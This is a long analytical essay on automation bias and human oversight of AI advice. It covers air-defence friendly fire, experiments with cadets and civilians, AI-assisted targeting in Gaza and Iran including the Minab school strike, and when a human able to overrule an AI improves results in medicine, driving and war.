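Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can teach people to over-rely on a machine. They compare Patriot with Aegis, which offers similar levels of automation. With either system, operators can identify aircraft themselves, let the software identify them, let it also pick out threats while a person decides whether to fire, or let it fire unless a person stops it.

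Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training consisted of rote drills with little practice in judgement. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the mistaken target. Requiring human approval did not prevent these errors because the Army had taught operators to approve the system's recommendations.

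The Navy tended to rely on its sailors' judgement. Several qualified people help identify an aircraft even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warns them that IFF may malfunction. But distrusting a machine doesn't always make people hold their fire. The same manual tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF response. An Aegis crew following that rule might also have fired at the Tornado.

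The comparison suggests that training caused the different errors, but doesn't establish it. The Navy manual is from three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. Patriot crews also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion. Aegis ships have since made other mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire, according to Fabey in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely.

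*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how militaries buy and develop software, and uses both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns as evidence. The official findings partly support this, since Patriot's broad missile criteria and the lack of altitudes on Aegis screens resulted from decisions made long before the operators went on duty. In its introduction to a report on Patriot by the Army psychologist John Hawley, the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the friendly fire to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

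### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

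Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% near the average score, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The average score was only about a quarter of the maximum.

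This pattern is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because the study counted switches toward both correct and incorrect advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to keep their first answer. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

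Another result suggests that knowing about AI helps people use it selectively. Among participants who had done badly during practice, nearly 70% of the switches made by those with the most AI background corrected a mistake, compared with about half for those with the least. But AI background, attitudes to AI and the other factors in the statistical model together predicted very little about who switched.

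### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested reliance on AI using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden.

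| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. The last row comes from an analysis of 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

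The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from them that both groups were more prone to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. The denominators again appear to include every easier round with AI advice. If the AI was right in about half of those rounds, cadets received right advice about 258 times, and 229 rejections would mean they turned down 89% of it. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already chosen the right answer and kept it. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so they would often have agreed with right advice before seeing it. The near-identical percentages are therefore not evidence that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to be corrected. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative AI reliance would avoid this problem because it counts only cases in which the person was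 wrong at first.

Cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%), while civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but less inclined to agree that AI is more accurate than people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were better at the task to begin with, and civilians got only 52% of their practice rounds right. The analysis adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The cadets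 were volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the experiment could not detect omission errors, such as an air-defence crew missing an attacker that the software had not flagged.

### What is known about serving officers

Most evidence about serving officers concerns their attitudes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite two studies as evidence that some military groups trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. One is a 2025 survey experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko, which used a conjoint design, varying several features of an imaginary system at once to see which of them changed people's answers. The other is an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow. An officer who expresses that conservative view in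 a questionnaire may still approve whatever appears on the screen during an attack, much as the pilots did with the false engine alert.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the participants were cadets who had never commanded a unit in war, and they were identifying pictures of aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit. Commanders also receive advice through subordinates, and an experiment on people working alone omits spoken reports like those that misled the captain of the *Vincennes*. Investigations cover real crews under extreme stress but, like crash records, mostly miss the errors that people correct. Researchers could study more realistic conditions by planting occasional wrong classifications in the simulators on which air-defence crews train, much as Festor and colleagues planted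 unsafe doses in their mock ward.

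## How were AI targeting recommendations handled in the Gaza and Iran wars?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software that proposes large numbers of targets. Most public information about how officers handled these proposals comes from journalists and their anonymous sources rather than military records, so outsiders cannot calculate how often officers accepted wrong recommendations or rejected correct ones.

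### From data to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to train computer vision on drone footage and other images. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. Officers now plan strikes in the resulting Maven Smart System by clicking and dragging, writes Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them by the fuel and munitions required, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise relevant documents.

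A naval base is usually a "deliberate" target, which analysts select long before any attack, unlike a launcher that appears in live video. They add it to a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list and would remove a site they knew to be a school. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the target again. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A commander then approves or refuses the strike.

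Any of these people can stop an attack, but they largely rely on the same database entry. If that entry is out of date, a recommendation can match the records and still be wrong.

A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken attack, because someone still has to judge whether the detected object is a threat. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, Shabibi writes. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

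### Lavender and a known error rate

Israel's Lavender system proposed people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* ran an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

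At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking the target's sex would save only the women among them. The officers said the people wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Such a database could still produce a list of suspects, so the two descriptions of the software may differ less than they seem to. They conflict most clearly over whether analysts checked each person, which only the army's own records could settle.

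Even if the officers' account is accurate, over-reliance is only part of the explanation, because their commanders knew and accepted the error rate. Under the threshold formula, approving every name that is 90% likely to be right makes sense only if killing a wrongly marked person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a real militant. That calculation leaves out bystanders, who are in danger whether or not the name is right. The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

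Commanders could also change the score at which Lavender marked someone. A lower cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them, so accuracy measured at one cut-off may not hold at another.

Later reporting also points to commanders' decisions. The New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024) reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after Hamas's attack that day, but said it had followed the law. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such orders may be following a policy, and officers could not change that policy by trusting the software less.

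### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. Some children were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

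The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 they show a fence separating the school from the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website.

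Estimates of the death toll from the Minab strike range from 157 to 182. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) gives 175 to 180. The highest figure, 182, is from Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press, however, reports that state media gave 168 as the total for everyone killed, which fits Airwars' list of names better.

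The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded this, according to officials who spoke to The Intercept, and so did the UN mission. The evidence that they used outdated intelligence is also strong, because officials' accounts in several news reports match the satellite images. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it, but conceded in July that old intelligence might have been a cause.

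The reason nobody corrected the mistake is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Cohen relies mainly on three sources, and EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the internal review. Their accounts suggest there were several chances to stop the strike.

| Chance to stop the strike | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
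| An analyst identifies the building as a school | One did so as early as seven years before, but the people developing targets did not know | Associated Press |
| Surveillance detects that the site has changed | A separate tool picked up the changes, but they never reached the database | The New Arab |
| The school appears on the no-strike list of protected sites | The list was out of date, and staff cuts had stopped work on updating it | Associated Press |
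| Specialists assess the risk to civilians | They did not assess this site | EconoTimes |
| Staff question the recommendation | Maven recommended the site, and some staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations | EconoTimes |
| Commanders heed warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" | Cohen |

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, although investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources say leaders also held off on ordering a standard review in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. It remains unclear whether anyone requested a comparison of satellite images before the strike, how highly Maven ranked the site, and whether the commanders saw a warning about this building or only about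 the database in general.

### Automation bias or old data?

Early public debate focused on whether Claude had chosen the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. Baker objects that the debate about Claude drew attention away from Maven, the system used for the targeting.

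Albergotti's sources blamed analysts for failing to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school, and said AI would have been unlikely to make these errors. Bloomberg's later account gives Maven a larger role but doesn't contradict the claim about old data. A person could have created the faulty entry, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and staff could have accepted the recommendation without checking it.

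This was automation bias only if staff let Maven's output replace a check they would otherwise have made. Anonymous participants in a review of the mistake said some staff trusted Maven too much, which supports that explanation, but they were reviewing their own organisation and may prefer to blame a machine. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, but that wouldn't rule out automation bias.

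Automation bias explains the bypassed warnings less well. According to The New Arab, they appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If so, commanders rejected correct automated warnings, which is under-reliance, when they approved a wrong target. If they knew the intelligence was old and proceeded to save time, they were taking a risk rather than being misled by a machine.

Maven's recommendation was no reason to think the intelligence was up to date. If Maven used the database's label without any check, it was as likely to recommend a school labelled as a base as a real base. A reviewer who treated the database and Maven as two separate sources supporting the target would have counted the same mistake twice.

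Checking should also have been quick, unlike in many military cases. The building had stood in the same place for years, and Albergotti writes that an internet search could have revealed the school. Searching for public information about 1,000 fixed sites, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. Preventing even one strike on a school would easily justify that work.

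The United States may not have had enough people to verify targets properly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites reports that hundreds of locations were added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said the targeting career field had declined for two decades. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

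Old data, haste and a shortage of reviewers could together have caused the strike without any automation bias. Trust in Maven may also have contributed, but there is much less evidence that it did. Investigators could test this by comparing sites that Maven recommended with similar sites that human planners proposed, measuring how long reviewers spent on each and how often they opened the underlying images.

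### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which cites CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

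Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military planes were already in the air, according to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and found the error. Commanders then called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

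The analyst made a commission error by accepting the chatbot's answer. But the people who then acted on the report apparently didn't know that AI had helped produce it, so they had no reason to watch for a chatbot's typical mistakes. An officer can therefore rely on AI without choosing to, by trusting a colleague's report.

Officials caught the error on a closer look because they went back to the source of the claim. A second officer who only reread the report for consistency might have approved it, since a false identification can fit into a coherent report. It is unclear why the officials looked again, so the case doesn't show that the military would reliably catch the next error. Several officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

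### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to find out whether Maven changed civilian harm across many strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looks at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date.

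| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the rise in that average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

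Maven may have contributed to both increases, since its purpose was to find more targets and process them faster. But shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration also loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have caused the same increases without any AI.

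The early software also performed poorly in new terrain, where its detection accuracy was below 30% and at times below 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the software on drone footage from there.

Firm conclusions are difficult mainly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. An exception came in 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets for strikes in Iraq that year. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Outsiders still can't tell whether the software made a mistake, an officer overruled a warning, or the target was correct and the student was nearby. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures don't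 show that it increased harm either.

### The case for faster targeting

Supporters of these systems argue that speed saves lives, because a commander who identifies a missile launcher in minutes can destroy it before it fires or drives away. Waiting for perfect information, they say, may lead to deaths among his own soldiers or civilians. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Officials also told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind China or another adversary.

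Palantir says that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians as well as winning wars. Minab offers some support for the idea that AI could help protect civilians, since software that compares satellite images might have detected the fence. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

The public evidence that Maven speeds up targeting is better than the evidence that it makes targeting more accurate. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. No comparable figure shows how often its recommendations are right, or how often officers catch the wrong ones.

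More accurate targeting could still kill more civilians if it leads to many more strikes. Suppose a military hits the wrong target in 2% of 1,000 strikes, then adopts software that halves the error rate and triples the number of strikes. It would hit 30 wrong targets instead of 20. Total harm could still fall if the additional strikes prevented attacks or shortened the war, but a lower error rate alone would not prove that it had.

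Shanahan, who supports military AI, told Albergotti that the military risked "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". According to Bot Mutiny, Maven falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons used in UN talks because people still decide whether to strike. Commanders can use the hours Maven saves to check each target more thoroughly or to approve more targets. If CNN's sources are right, commanders chose to approve more targets at the start of the Iran war.

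## Does a human who can overrule the AI improve the result?

An operator who overrules an AI corrects some of its mistakes and replaces some of its correct outputs with wrong ones. Her veto improves the result only if the corrections prevent more harm than the new errors cause, which depends on her skill, the AI's accuracy and how serious each kind of error is.

### When a veto helps

Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, d the share of its wrong outputs that the operator catches and corrects, and s the share of its right outputs that she spoils. Ca and Cr are again the losses from following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Her veto helps when

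(1 − p) × d × Ca > p × s × Cr.

The left side is the harm she prevents in an average case, and the right side is the harm she causes. Unlike the acceptance threshold, which applies to a single decision, this condition applies to the whole arrangement.

A reviewer who improves one AI's results can worsen those of a more accurate AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that she corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. She then does more harm than good if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 9% of cases.

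| In 1,000 cases | Older AI, 80% right | Newer AI, 96% right |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 200 | 40 |
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 20 |
| Right answers she spoils | 40 | 48 |
| Final accuracy | 86% | 93.2% |
| Difference from the AI alone | +6 points | −2.8 points |

A human who can overrule the AI stops being useful once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. But if leaving an error uncorrected is ten times as bad as overruling a correct answer, the human remains useful until the AI is right about 99% of the time.

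In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. Whether such a veto improves the result depends heavily on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both were equally harmful, the veto would make things worse once more than 74% of the recommendations were safe. If letting an unsafe dose through were 100 times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the veto would help until 99.7% were safe.

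In practice, a reviewer who checks less as errors become rare corrects few errors and introduces few, so the result is about the same as the AI's alone. Catching an error isn't always enough to improve the result, because a doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis, for example, still has to find the correct one.

### Pairs compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the results mostly apply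 to humans who can overrule the AI.

When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI they reached 69%, which is lower than the AI's own accuracy because they rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. At classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and with the AI they reached 90%, which is higher than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

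Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the human or the AI alone is a demanding test. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better, and picking the higher of two imprecise scores afterwards tends to overstate the winner's performance slightly.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the claim that a human in the loop guarantees oversight, infers from these results that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The results don't establish this, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, not the same people before and after an upgrade. In the invented example, the reviewer began to lower the AI's accuracy after the upgrade, but final accuracy still rose from 86% to 93.2%.

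The pattern also holds for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported in *AutoAnalysis* 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a comparison with the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall looks larger than before, but the intervals overlap. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

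Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why a human and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

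Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's estimate did not on average, even though it moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. With the AI's estimate, they became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues found two errors that together explain this. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while giving their own nearly full weight. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI have both noticed the same faint shadow, the AI's middling estimate adds little information, but she may count the shadow twice and become more worried. This double counting explains how the AI's advice could do harm, since underweighting alone would only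 have reduced its benefit.

Their remedy is to assign each scan to the AI or to a radiologist, depending on the AI's estimate. The AI would decide the cases it was confident about, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its answer. If a human reading costs $10 and a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half. Compared with having radiologists read every scan, the most accurate version of this policy would make fewer costly errors and save $4.90 a case.

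Experiments with fact-checkers led to a similar policy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest had almost no further benefit. Moehring told Krass (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025) that fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% sure, mainly because they overrated their own information.

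Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology study, also wrote a commentary with the cardiologist Eric Topol that argues for dividing the work, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

Under such a policy, nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes. The savings were also calculated from the experiment rather than measured in a working clinic. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read scans differently if they knew they received only the ones the AI was unsure about. The Swedish MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's decisions, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

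### Doctors and stronger language models

Three randomised trials allow a comparison of doctors, a language model, and doctors using the model. Their scores measure different things, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
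| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In their 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4's score on its own came from only three runs through the same six cases. The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so better prompting may explain part of the gap between the model and the physicians.

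The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study came much closer to matching the AI. The AI's lead over them was not statistically significant, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

In the kidney trial, doctors missed far more correct diagnoses by failing to take GPT-5's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor adopted the correct diagnosis in only 85 of them. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after bad advice. The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so this result doesn't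 measure how well doctors resisted its errors.

Newer models often beat doctors when both work alone. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested both on 150 invented consultations in Polish, each requiring them to question a simulated patient. Eight physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes a competing product, which scored 82.0%.

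An AI also outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency department records, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Real records may be harder for a model than invented patients. Neither comparison shows what happens when a doctor can overrule the AI, but both suggest that doctors increasingly work with AI that outperforms them, the condition in which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses.

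In a study of skin cancer diagnosis, an AI beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists, LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Weaker doctors can also have information that the AI lacks. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, pooling answers from people and AI was more accurate than using either alone because they made different mistakes. Pooling gives every opinion a fixed influence on the result, whereas a veto lets one person discard the AI's answer entirely.

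### What driverless taxis show about supervised cars

Driverless taxis have no driver to overrule the software, so their crash record shows how it can perform without one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. In data through January 2025, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The mileage was too small to compare deaths alone, since about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on US roads.

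The study supports replacing an average driver with Waymo's software on those roads. It doesn't show that a Level 2 car would be safer if its driver stopped supervising. Waymo's cars use different sensors and software, operate in areas the company has chosen, and can get advice from remote workers. A Level 2 system may depend on its driver to correct mistakes that Waymo's software wouldn't make.

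The study also does not test whether a driver with a brake pedal would make a Waymo safer. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one of every million manoeuvres and the driver corrected 90% of those, she would improve safety only if she turned fewer than about nine in every ten million safe manoeuvres into equally dangerous ones. A direct test would compare the same software on the same roads with and without a supervising driver.

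### Why accuracy does not settle the military case

For a military strike, several terms in the condition are hard to measure, and one part of the decision has no correct answer. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. This is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on what people are doing. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who takes part in the fighting can become one. The truth about a target may never emerge, so even the AI's error rate can remain unknown.

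Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but there is no agreed way to weigh their lives against the destruction of a launcher. Two conscientious commanders could agree on every fact and still disagree about the attack. An AI trained on past decisions would reproduce earlier commanders' values, which may be wrong.

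Many people also believe that a person should answer for a killing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using an autonomous weapon is wrong if no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. One objection is that the commander who deploys the weapon could accept responsibility in advance. Sparrow replies that this would be unfair if the commander could neither predict nor control what the weapon did.

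Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that software cannot judge intent in close combat on the ground. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, and he immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". He accepts that AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

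His story supports the argument about responsibility better than the one about accuracy, because human judgement failed even with several sources of information available. Anyone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should prefer an autonomous weapon if it causes fewer of them, but people who think a human must make the decision to kill may accept more deaths to keep that decision human. They then have to say how many more deaths they would accept.

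A hurried approval may add neither accuracy nor responsibility. If officers spend 20 seconds on each name, as one reportedly did with Lavender, the results will be close to those of the software alone. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, as saying that there were always officers who didn't question their sources, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

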